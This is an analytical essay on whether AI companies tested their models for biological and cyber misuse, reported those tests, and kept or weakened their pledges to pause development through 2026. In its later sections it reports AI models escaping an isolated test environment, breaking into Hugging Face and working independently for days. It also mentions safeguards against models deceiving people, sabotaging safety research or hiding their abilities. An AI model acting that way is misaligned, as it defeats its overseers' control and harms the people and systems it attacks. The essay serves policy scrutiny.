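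That calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem. A company can test a model while still training it, and many customers pay for support, security and convenience as well as ability. The four-month figure is also an average across many abilities, so the gap in the skills that matter for misuse may be larger or smaller.

If attackers can download an open-weight model that is just as good, testing a closed model and adding safeguards also prevent less harm. In the example, testing raised a model's value to society from 20 to 90. If attackers could do half the damage with a free model anyway, testing would prevent an expected harm of 40 instead of 80, and society would gain 30 from it instead of 70. The company's own reason to test would shrink less, because victims will seek compensation from the developer whose model the attacker used.

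A company with closed models can use this argument as an excuse, so it matters whether the free model really is as good at the harmful task. The argument is weakest for the most capable closed models, because by definition no free model matches them yet, and their tests are the ones that could reveal a new danger.

There is little direct evidence that open-weight rivals have led any company to shorten its tests. The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI was chasing companies that included Meta, which was then giving away the weights of its leading models, but also Google, whose leading models were closed.

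### The case that competition encourages testing

Coming second may hurt a company less than it does in the race models. Askell and colleagues point out that a latecomer can learn from the leader's research, see what customers want and wait until the rules are clearer. Some studies they cite conclude that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. Anthropic let OpenAI go first in 2022 but is now one of the leading companies. This one case is weak evidence, though, because a company that waited and failed would not be around to serve as an example.

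Customers may also prefer a careful company. This pressure is strongest for failures that hurt the customer, such as an agent that deletes a firm's files or leaks its data. A bank that has suffered such a failure will switch suppliers, and other banks will hear about it. The bank has much less reason to switch over a model that endangers strangers, so competition for customers should improve reliability tests much more than tests for biological misuse.

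Companies copy one another's safety practices, as they did with safety frameworks and restricted programmes for cyber defenders. By September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That month the two companies, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed a White House document promising to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing a shared body to test models before release.

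The companies' reasons for expanding outside evaluation are less clear. NPR notes that the expansion followed a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved. Fear of another incident like the Hugging Face one, or of action by Congress, would explain it as well as competition for customers would. The talks about a shared testing body, by contrast, began before the alarm in September, after Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published an essay in July that prompted them.

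Companies have mostly copied what outsiders can see, such as a published framework, a named programme or a well-known evaluator. A company competing for a reputation for safety has good reason to match these visible practices, but much less reason to match the effort behind them.

### Did the delays of 2026 cost companies customers?

In 2026 some companies delayed or restricted their models, so it is possible in principle to check whether they lost customers. In the clearest case, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the quarter after it stopped holding Mythos back, according to Bloomberg. That rules out a collapse in sales, but not a smaller loss. If the delay reduced sales by 5%, Anthropic lost almost $900 million that quarter, and the loss wouldn't be visible in the total because the business was growing so fast.

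The effect on users is even less clear. To measure it, an outsider would need to know how many customers each company gained and lost each month, and which of them had wanted the delayed model. Total user numbers would not show, for example, that a security firm had moved its most valuable work to a rival if its office staff kept using the old chatbot.

Other delays are too recent or too indirect to show how delay affects sales. The training delay that Anthropic announced in November can't affect sales until its next model would have been ready. OpenAI said its pauses in training slowed its research, but its existing products stayed on sale.

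Even with better figures, a comparison between companies that waited and companies that didn't would be hard to interpret. Anthropic's delay was partial, since selected partners could already buy Mythos Preview. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their work in the summer, and a company loses less by delaying when its rival has paused too. Companies also choose when to wait. One with a comfortable lead and plenty of revenue can risk a delay, whereas one about to lose its biggest customers may release at once, so the delays that happened were probably among the less commercially damaging ones.

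## Have companies run and reported the tests they promised?

Before any law required it, most leading AI companies had promised governments that they would test their models for biological and cyber misuse. Outsiders can only partly check whether companies kept that promise, because a company that publishes nothing may have tested thoroughly, badly or not at all. They can more easily check whether companies reported their tests, and whether the reports support the companies' conclusions.

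### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. The first, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to do "internal and external red-teaming" on national security concerns "such as bio, cyber, and other safety areas". For major releases, the companies would also bring in independent experts and examine whether a model made weapons easier to develop or helped someone exploit software flaws. They also committed to publish reports that include "the safety evaluations conducted", as far as they could responsibly disclose them. Eight more companies signed in September 2023, and Apple followed in July 2024.

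The promise covers fewer models than it seems to. The July version applied only to models more powerful overall than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. A company had promised nothing about a new model that trailed the best ones, even if that model was dangerous. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one, so it still excludes models smaller or cheaper than the company's best.

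Neither version specifies how much testing is enough, so a company that hired one biologist for an afternoon could claim to have done external red-teaming. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues took effect. No such US federal law has taken effect, but a company could argue that the European or Californian rules meet that condition.

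In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included xAI, Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu (now Z.ai), none of which had signed the White House commitments. The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deploying them, to set thresholds for severe risks, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised to be open about how they did this, except for dangerous or commercially sensitive information. The commitments cover severe risks in general, so each company decides in its own framework how to treat biology and hacking.

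### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) split the White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average overstates the companies' performance, because many earned full marks for labelling AI-made images and sound when they didn't make any. Without the four labelling indicators, the average falls to about 46%.

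Companies averaged 35% on the three indicators for red-teaming. Seven showed that they had red-teamed their models internally, and eight showed that they had used outsiders. Only Anthropic and OpenAI met the third indicator by showing that they had covered every risk on the White House's list, which includes bias and self-replication as well as weapons and hacking. A company could test for biological and cyber misuse and still fail that indicator if it left out another risk on the list. Six companies, including Apple and IBM, met none of the three.

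All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) received credit for reporting safety evaluations. Wang and colleagues attribute the companies' openness about capabilities to market forces, since customers want to know what they are buying.

These scores measure what companies disclosed and are a poor guide to what they did. Wang and colleagues used only material that the companies themselves had released by 31 December 2024, and a zero means they found no adequate evidence there. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish such evidence, so a company could keep its promise to test and still score zero. It could also earn the point with a mediocre test, because the indicators were not scored for quality.

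The two scorers initially agreed on about three-quarters of their decisions, and much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments. A low score also means less for some signatories because they mostly don't build their own models.

The scores also cannot show that the promise caused any testing. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 before it signed. The seven companies that signed first had an average score of 69%, compared with about 45% for those that signed in September 2023. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing practices fitted the commitments better.

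### Late and missing reports in 2025

Several releases in 2025 came without the reports that companies had led readers to expect. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without a model card, calling the release experimental and saying it had already tested the model. It published a short card about three weeks later and a fuller technical report in June. The "experimental" label is a weak excuse for the delay, since an attacker can use an experimental model as easily as a finished one. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise, and Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments.

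OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April without a system card, saying the model did not need one because it was not a frontier model. That is a fair reading of the White House wording, since OpenAI already offered models that were stronger overall. But a model that is weaker overall can still be better at a skill that matters for misuse, such as programming, and OpenAI itself decided whether the exemption applied.

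Meta released Llama 4 and its model card on 5 April. In the card, Meta said it had assessed chemical, biological and cyber risks, but it gave no scores that would let a reader check the assessment. Because Llama 4 was open-weight, a mistake would have been hard to correct after release.

xAI took longest to publish anything. It released Grok 4 on 9 July and published the model card on 20 August, six weeks later. In the meantime one of its safety advisers said that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities. The later card makes this believable, but customers had been using the model for six weeks before anyone outside could look at the results.

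These cases show that companies treated the report as something that could wait, but none proves that a company skipped a test. A late report is less useful because it can no longer influence the release.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asks a panel of outside experts to grade AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2025). The edition published on 17 July found that only three of the seven companies it covered, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had reported substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as biological or cyber terrorism. The institute recommended that the other four publish their tests in future model cards. It finished scoring before it could take account of Grok 4.

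One reviewer wrote that even the three leaders' reports usually failed to explain how a given test related to the risk, and that they left "very low confidence that dangerous capabilities are being detected in time".

### Nine companies in June 2026

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* came out in December 2025 and covered eight companies, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). The next edition (Future of Life Institute, 2026) covers nine and lists the tests that each company reported for one leading model.

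| Company and model | Biological tests reported | Cyber tests reported | Company's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | Red-teaming by experts, virology tasks, design tasks | Capture-the-flag, exploiting flaws in real software, a network simulation run by AISI | Biology: needs strict safeguards, but below the threshold for novel weapons. Cyber: similar to Opus 4.6 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Laboratory troubleshooting compared with experts, design tasks | Capture-the-flag, 15 network scenarios, search for flaws in widely used software | "High" but below "Critical" in both |
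| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Question sets, expert scenarios compared with web search | Challenges ranging from single skills to whole attacks | Biology: below the early-warning level. Cyber: above it, but below the full threshold |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, tasks for agents | Capture-the-flag, more realistic challenges, social engineering | Biology: "high" without safeguards, "moderate or lower" with them. Cyber: "moderate" |
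| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Question sets | One question set, one set of capture-the-flag exercises | No risk level given |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | No details | One score, presented as a measure of ability | None |
| DeepSeek, V4 | None | None | None |
| Alibaba Cloud, Qwen 3.5 Max | None | None | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | None | None | None |

Five of the nine companies reported both biological and cyber tests, up from three of seven a year earlier. Meta is the clearest addition. xAI's tests are much thinner, and one reviewer found "gaping holes" in its risk assessment. In 2026 the panel raised OpenAI's grade for risk assessment from C to C+, Google DeepMind's from C− to C+, Meta's from D to D+ and xAI's from F to D−. Anthropic stayed at C+, and the other four companies received an F.

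Z.ai's technical report gives GLM-5's score on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can find flaws in real open-source software, but no comparable score for biological misuse. This fits the pattern that cyber results help sell a model, while biological results mostly don't.

DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so they break no promise by publishing nothing. Chinese companies also look more to government rules than to public pledges, and China has no binding national rules on testing for these dangers. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but neither had published a safety framework by June 2026, 16 months after the deadline. This is the clearest broken promise in the index because confirming it doesn't require judging the quality of anyone's tests. xAI also missed the deadline and had only a draft in July 2025, but it published its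 framework that August.

Mistral may have tested more than it has made public. It signed the European Code of Practice, so if Mistral Large 3 counts as a model with systemic risk, the European Commission's AI Office may have seen unpublished results.

The index has the same basic limit as the study by Wang and colleagues. The Future of Life Institute relies on public documents and on a survey that five of the nine companies answered, and it can't verify what the companies say. It looked at one model from each company, and not always the strongest. Anthropic, for example, had already built the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The evidence ends on 3 June 2026, so the index cannot show whether companies reported more about the models they released that summer.

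The grades warrant more caution than the list of tests. Not all seven experts on the panel graded every subject, and each could weigh the evidence as they chose. The overall grade also reflects whether a company endorsed an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, which is a political position rather than a safety practice, though this does not affect the grade for risk assessment. The overall findings also include weakened promises to pause development, which Axios featured in the headline of *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

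### Do the reports support their conclusions?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the monitoring site AI Lab Watch, has argued that companies often did not run and report the biology tests they had promised. In *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), he recalls that until that spring, AI companies said their models had no dangerous capabilities. He had written at the time that their test reports did not support this claim. By the time of the essay, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said their most powerful models might substantially help extremists, though not states, create biological weapons.

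A company that says its model can't cause serious harm needs a convincing capability test. After admitting that the model may be capable of it, the company has to show that its filters stop misuse and that its security would keep extremists from stealing the weights. Underestimating the model's ability is then less of a problem, while a weak safeguard test is more of one. The company still needs capability tests for the next threshold, such as Anthropic's for novel weapons.

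Google DeepMind's position is harder to follow. In 2025, Stein-Perlman counted it among the companies whose models might be dangerous in biology, but in 2026 the company placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its early-warning level. It said the model provides accurate and usable information but not instructions that are novel or complete enough. That may be right, but it is unclear whether the models, the tests or the standard had changed.

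STREAM, a reporting standard published by McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, lists what a reader needs to judge a chemical or biological test. A report should explain which threat the test relates to, how the testers built and scored it, how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability, and how people perform on the same questions. It should also explain how the results led to the conclusion and what result would have changed it. Following the standard does not establish that the company chose the right test. A company could follow all of it and still report a weak test, but readers would then be able to see the weakness.

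OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 shows why readers need human scores to interpret a model's score. On one set of questions about fixing failed laboratory procedures, an expert at the 80th percentile scored 36.4%. A model that scored 40% would have done better than about four-fifths of the experts, but anyone who saw only the 40% would think it had done poorly.

The number of attempts can change a score just as much. A model with a 20% chance of solving a cyber exercise on each independent attempt has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12. Anthropic reported its 96% on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag exercises, for single attempts. Meta reported results on the same set for between one and 30 attempts, and OpenAI allowed 12 on its own exercises. All three choices are legitimate, but a reader who didn't know about them could easily rank the models wrongly.

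For cyber misuse, OpenAI's conclusion about GPT-5.5 is the easiest to check. OpenAI rated the model below "Critical" because it could not, on its own, produce complete working attacks on well-protected real software. Evidence that it could would have changed the rating. The model may have failed because it had too little computing power or because the targets were poorly chosen, but outside testers can try to show that it is capable of such attacks.

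Anthropic's evidence only partly supports its statement that Opus 4.7 is "roughly similar" to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 gained partial control more than twice as often as Opus 4.6, though far less often than Mythos Preview. Partial control is not a finished attack, and Anthropic had tried to limit Opus 4.7's cyber skills during training. But Anthropic also acknowledged that the newest models scored close to the maximum on its capture-the-flag tests, so similar scores on those tests are little evidence of similar ability.

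In Google's cyber tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro did significantly worse with Deep Think, a mode that spends more computing on each answer, than without it. More computing usually helps, so the mode may be badly suited to tasks that require many short steps with tools, or the testers may not have got the model's best performance in that mode. Google tested both ways and disclosed the difference, which is better than reporting only the more reassuring score.

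### Results with and without safeguards

A single score can also fail to distinguish a model that cannot help an attacker from one that refuses to. Suppose two models are each asked 100 dangerous questions. The first could answer 80 correctly, but its safeguards block nine out of ten answers, so it gives 8 correct answers. The second has no safeguards and can answer only 8 correctly. A company that tested only the finished products would report the same score for both. If an attacker got around the safeguards, the first model would give ten times as many correct answers as the second.

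Meta's report on Muse Spark avoids this problem for biology by rating the model's risk both without safeguards ("high") and with them ("moderate or lower"). The lower rating depends on the safeguards working, so the safeguard tests deserve at least as much detail as the capability tests. Meta ran its most sensitive biological tests without outside tools and described the results as a lower bound, so even the "high" rating may understate what the model could do.

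In 2025 the Future of Life Institute recommended that Google DeepMind publish test results for its models without guardrails. A year later, its index listed tests of models trained not to refuse, or with safeguards removed, for Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, but none among Google's own tests. Google did let outside testers use a model with its safety filters switched off. This is only a partial substitute, because a model trained to refuse can still do so without the filters.

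Companies have a stronger reason to withhold the test questions and answers than to withhold an overall rating of the unprotected model. A company might object that criminals could use the rating to choose which model to attack, but companies already advertise how capable their models are.

### More detail, but no new trials with people

The leading companies now explain much more in their reports about how they tested their models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe the tools they gave their models and the extra attempts or computing they allowed. According to the 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta released the same model version they had put through the final round of safety tests. Google changed its model after that round but described the changes. In 2025, critics complained that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version than the one it released.

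Thresholds have improved less. They are rarely numerical, so a company can see its results before deciding whether they meet the threshold. OpenAI made this harder for some of its biological tests of GPT-5.5 by setting numerical thresholds in advance.

Trials with people have become rarer. In 2025 the institute credited only Anthropic with running biological trials with human participants. In 2026 it found no such trial for any of the nine models. Anthropic had run two for Opus 4.6, including one in which experts with doctorates had to work out a laboratory protocol, but it tested Opus 4.7 only with red-teaming, long tasks and question sets. OpenAI had not mentioned a randomised trial since its report on GPT-5. Google's supporting report for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Pro, drew on preliminary results from a laboratory trial with novices, but that trial had used the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

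A company can reasonably leave out such a trial if it already assumes that its model could help a novice and applies strict safeguards, because another novice trial may not change any decision. Opus 4.7 also came soon after Opus 4.6, and Anthropic judged it less capable than Mythos Preview. This defence doesn't apply to Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google judged to be below its early-warning level in biology. A trial could have shown that judgement to be wrong.

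## Have companies acted on the results as they promised?

A test protects the public only if a bad result changes what the company does with the model. In their safety frameworks, companies therefore also promise to act on results by adding safeguards, restricting a release or halting development. The leading companies have mostly kept their promises to add safeguards, but since 2023 they have weakened their promises to halt development or made them depend on what rivals do.

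### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a set of if-then commitments. If a model gained an ability such as helping to make biological weapons, the company would introduce stricter safeguards, and it had to wait if they weren't ready. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, implicitly required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. The second version, published in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

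Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic still promises filters for biology at least as robust as its first ones, controls on who may bypass them, and continual red-teaming. Protecting a model's weights against well-resourced thieves is now among the recommendations, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The change affects future, more dangerous models, and GovAI, a research organisation, notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

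Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations:

- If it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If all its close competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither promise covers the situation that worried Anthropic, in which close rivals have weak safeguards. Keeping the first promise also weakens it, because a long delay lets rivals catch up. The second requires strong evidence about every close competitor. If there were four competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of providing convincing evidence, the chance that all four did so would be 41%.

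Both promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic currently defines by how much they speed up AI research. A model could cross the policy's threshold for novel biological weapons without triggering either promise. The policy's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

Anthropic has since softened the impression that it would never pause alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, says the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. Outsiders can't hold Anthropic to this, because it promises only to consider pausing. Anthropic had explained in April that it was always free to pause in such situations.

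In May 2026 Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons. Previously, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support. Now it must be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to recruit. The revision also lowers the scale of harm that counts, from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it. But a model that greatly helps an expert team without being able to replace such a specialist could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

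In an earlier case, Anthropic relaxed a rule it had found hard to follow. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, the company reported that it had finished a round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques. The lapses were small and Anthropic disclosed them itself, but it responded to the missed deadline by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

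### Why Anthropic gave up the pledge

Anthropic's main reason is that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". This collective action problem is the same prisoner's dilemma that the two invented companies face.

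Anthropic gives other reasons too. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But those tests don't prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported gave ambiguous results, and stronger models were available by the time it finished. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous evidence persuades few of them. It also says that some safeguards may be impossible for one company alone. RAND concluded, in a report that Anthropic cites, that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

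The last reason is the most convincing, since a company that has promised the impossible can keep its promise only by stopping indefinitely. The ambiguity of the tests is a weaker reason to drop the pledge, because the earlier policy already covered unclear results by requiring Anthropic to show that a model was safely below a threshold. Anthropic also concedes that the situation it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones overtake them, had not yet arisen. It therefore wasn't escaping a pause that was already due, but it also had no experience of how a pause would affect it.

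Critics object that people had relied on the promise. Thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some had made important decisions because of it. In another post on the new policy, he argues that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with its own judgement of which arguments are reasonable, though he credits it for admitting the change openly. The admission lets employees and customers reconsider their trust in the company, but it may also make them doubt the promises in the new version, which Anthropic can rewrite in the same way.

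Part of the new policy relies on published goals that Anthropic does not treat as firm commitments. One was to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters, and for that method to match everything outside participants found through its rewards programme. By Anthropic's own assessment in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

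### Clauses about rivals at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Under the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, the company would not release a model whose risk remained "high" after safeguards, or continue developing one whose risk remained "critical". The April 2025 version added an exception that lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger in the world has really changed, judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

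Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, in May 2024, that it would pause development or release, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready. In February 2025 it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's, which applies only if a rival first releases something dangerous.

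Meta's February 2025 framework committed the company to stop developing a model if its risk was critical and could not be reduced, and not to release a model if its risk was high. Meta based these ratings on whether the model would uniquely enable an attack, so the thresholds included a comparison with other available tools. A model as dangerous as its rivals could be rated below "high" because attackers already had an alternative.

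In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or withdrawn pledges to pause unilaterally. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts" and argued that it had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share that concern. Their views could affect how harshly they judge the changes, but readers can check the changes themselves by comparing the old and new wording.

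The finding applies to promises to pause and does not mean that all four companies removed their safeguards. The reviewers still gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B−, and recommended that it restore the old commitment. They also criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its internal safety advisers, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who could halt a release without the executives' agreement. A clause about rivals is more dangerous if the people who decide when to use it are also responsible for sales.

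### Does a model add little risk once a rival's is available?

The clauses about rivals are based on the assumption that strict safeguards prevent little harm if an attacker can use another company's model. That is true in the extreme case, where anyone can download an equally dangerous model and remove its safeguards.

If the rival's model has some protection, the answer depends on whether the two companies' safeguards stop the same people. Suppose 100 attackers each try both models. The rival's safeguards stop 50 of them, and the careful company's stop 95. The careful company then lowers its standard and stops only 51, still slightly more than the rival.

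| How the safeguards overlap | Attackers who succeed before the change | Attackers who succeed after it |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who gets past the careful company also gets past the rival | 50 | 50 |
| Getting past one company has no bearing on getting past the other | 52.5 | 74.5 |

In the first case the change does no harm, because every attacker the careful company newly lets through had already succeeded elsewhere. In the second, 22 more attackers succeed. Real safeguards probably fall between the two cases, since a skilled attacker does better against both companies, but a trick that works on one model often fails on another. A company can therefore increase the total harm even if it remains more protective than its rival. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would rule out the change in the second case, if OpenAI measured the overlap correctly.

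A comparison with rivals can also hide a gradual increase in danger. If each new model raises the total risk by 10% compared with what is already available, every company can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the risk more than doubles after eight releases.

The rival's model may also become unavailable. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026 and that the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended within days. A company that had lowered its safeguards because of Fable 5 would have had to raise them again. A model is almost certain to remain available only if its weights are public.

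If a comparison with rivals plays a major part in Anthropic's decision to go ahead, the company must explain the comparison in a published risk report. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. This at least exposes the argument to people who did not build the model. These requirements would not help if Anthropic misjudged its rivals, and Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it will often lack good information about them.

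### Claude Opus 4 and the ASL-3 safeguards

The clearest example of a company doing what its framework required is Anthropic's use of the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Since October 2024, Anthropic's policy had required it to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold. The company's tests left open how much Opus 4 would help with biological weapons, so it couldn't make that case and had to apply the stricter safeguards.

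In the same month, on 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who tries to steal the model. Until then, the only insiders it had excluded were those working for a state with highly sophisticated methods. Anthropic said that the biological danger at this level comes from many people using an unprotected model, which is more likely to happen through a general method of defeating the filters than through theft. That is reasonable for the biological threat, but revising a standard just as the company has to meet it invites suspicion.

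The episode shows that a promise can lead a company to spend money on safeguards after an inconclusive test. According to Anthropic, the policy also prompted it to develop more accurate filters, and some other companies have since introduced similar ones for biological weapons. But Anthropic describes the costs as reasonable, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would have done if the only way to comply had been to cancel the model.

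### GPT-5.3-Codex and the Midas Project's complaint

OpenAI faced a similarly unclear result in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached the "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but treated it as if it had. It was the first model OpenAI treated this way. Fortune (2026) lists the resulting safeguards against misuse: safety training, automated monitoring, limiting advanced capabilities to trusted users, and action against people who broke the rules.

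The Midas Project's complaint under California's SB 53 concerned a different set of safeguards in OpenAI's framework, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

OpenAI's defence depends on its claim that the model could not work alone for long periods. But *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI has no definitive test for that ability and relied on indirect tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks independently.

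OpenAI may always have intended this interpretation, but it published the clarification in the safety report that accompanied the model. It could have clarified the framework before the release, as SB 53 allows. A company's rule limits it much less if the company explains what the rule means on the day it first applies.

No official finding on the complaint had become public by early December 2026, and the California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In July the Midas Project renewed its argument after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…* that those models had apparently worked independently for days. OpenAI would struggle to apply its February defence to them, since it had rated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, "High" for cyber risk. That doesn't prove the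 defence was wrong in February, because it concerned an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

The case is fairly favourable to OpenAI on misuse, because the company added safeguards after cyber testing gave an uncertain result. The dispute is about whether OpenAI also protected itself against the model.

### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided to withhold Claude Mythos Preview from the public after much clearer test results. The model was the first to complete AISI's 32-step network attack. According to the Future of Life Institute, it also found thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks without human guidance, in some runs for less than $50.

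Anthropic limited the model to selected companies and maintainers of critical software, and worked on safeguards for a later public version. Its framework did not require the restriction, because it contained no cyber threshold. Anthropic couldn't argue that attackers already had an equally good alternative, because no rival had shown the same ability.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead to follow its mission. The Mythos restriction is probably an example, though sales to approved partners reduced the cost. thezvi agrees that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its short-term interests, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has little choice. Anthropic itself imposed the restrictions from April to June, while the government imposed the suspension of Fable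 5, so only the restrictions are evidence of how Anthropic acts when it is free to choose.

The case also shows that a framework is an incomplete guide to what a company will do. Readers of Anthropic's policy could not have predicted that the company would keep a model off the market for months because of a cyber test result, and they cannot rely on it to do so again.

### GPT-6 Astra and the "Critical" threshold

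OpenAI's framework sets a threshold for cyberattack capability at which development should stop. A model reaches this threshold, called "Critical", if it can independently find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems, or if it can plan and carry out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. Nolan quotes the framework as requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

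On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was at this level, and paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it announced that Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing the model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers received access to the model's full abilities.

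Outside results at the time did not clearly settle which rating Astra should get. Astra had solved none of the "Elite" challenges in Irregular's tests, so OpenAI could have argued for a lower rating and released the model with fewer restrictions. It chose the stricter rating instead. Three months later, Astra solved AISI's hardest cyber range, which makes that choice look justified.

OpenAI can release a "Critical" model without breaking its framework, because the ban on development lasts only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards. Outsiders can see that OpenAI restricted the model, but it is harder for them to judge whether the safeguards are good enough, since OpenAI both writes the Critical standard and decides whether it has met that standard.

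OpenAI may also have applied the rating too late. After the Hugging Face breach in July, several specialists told Nolan that the models involved appeared to have already reached "Critical". OpenAI did not say whether they had, but said it would publish a technical report. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models had crossed the threshold but conceded that its wording left room for dispute. The threshold requires exploits "of all severity levels", and the breach may not have included the most severe kind. If the specialists were right, the framework required OpenAI to stop developing those models in July. OpenAI paused some training in the following weeks but gave other reasons.

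### Pauses that followed incidents

OpenAI made costly pauses in its training in 2026, but not in response to tests of what a criminal could do with a model. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its isolated test environment. The August pause lasted two weeks and halted reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models OpenAI planned to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

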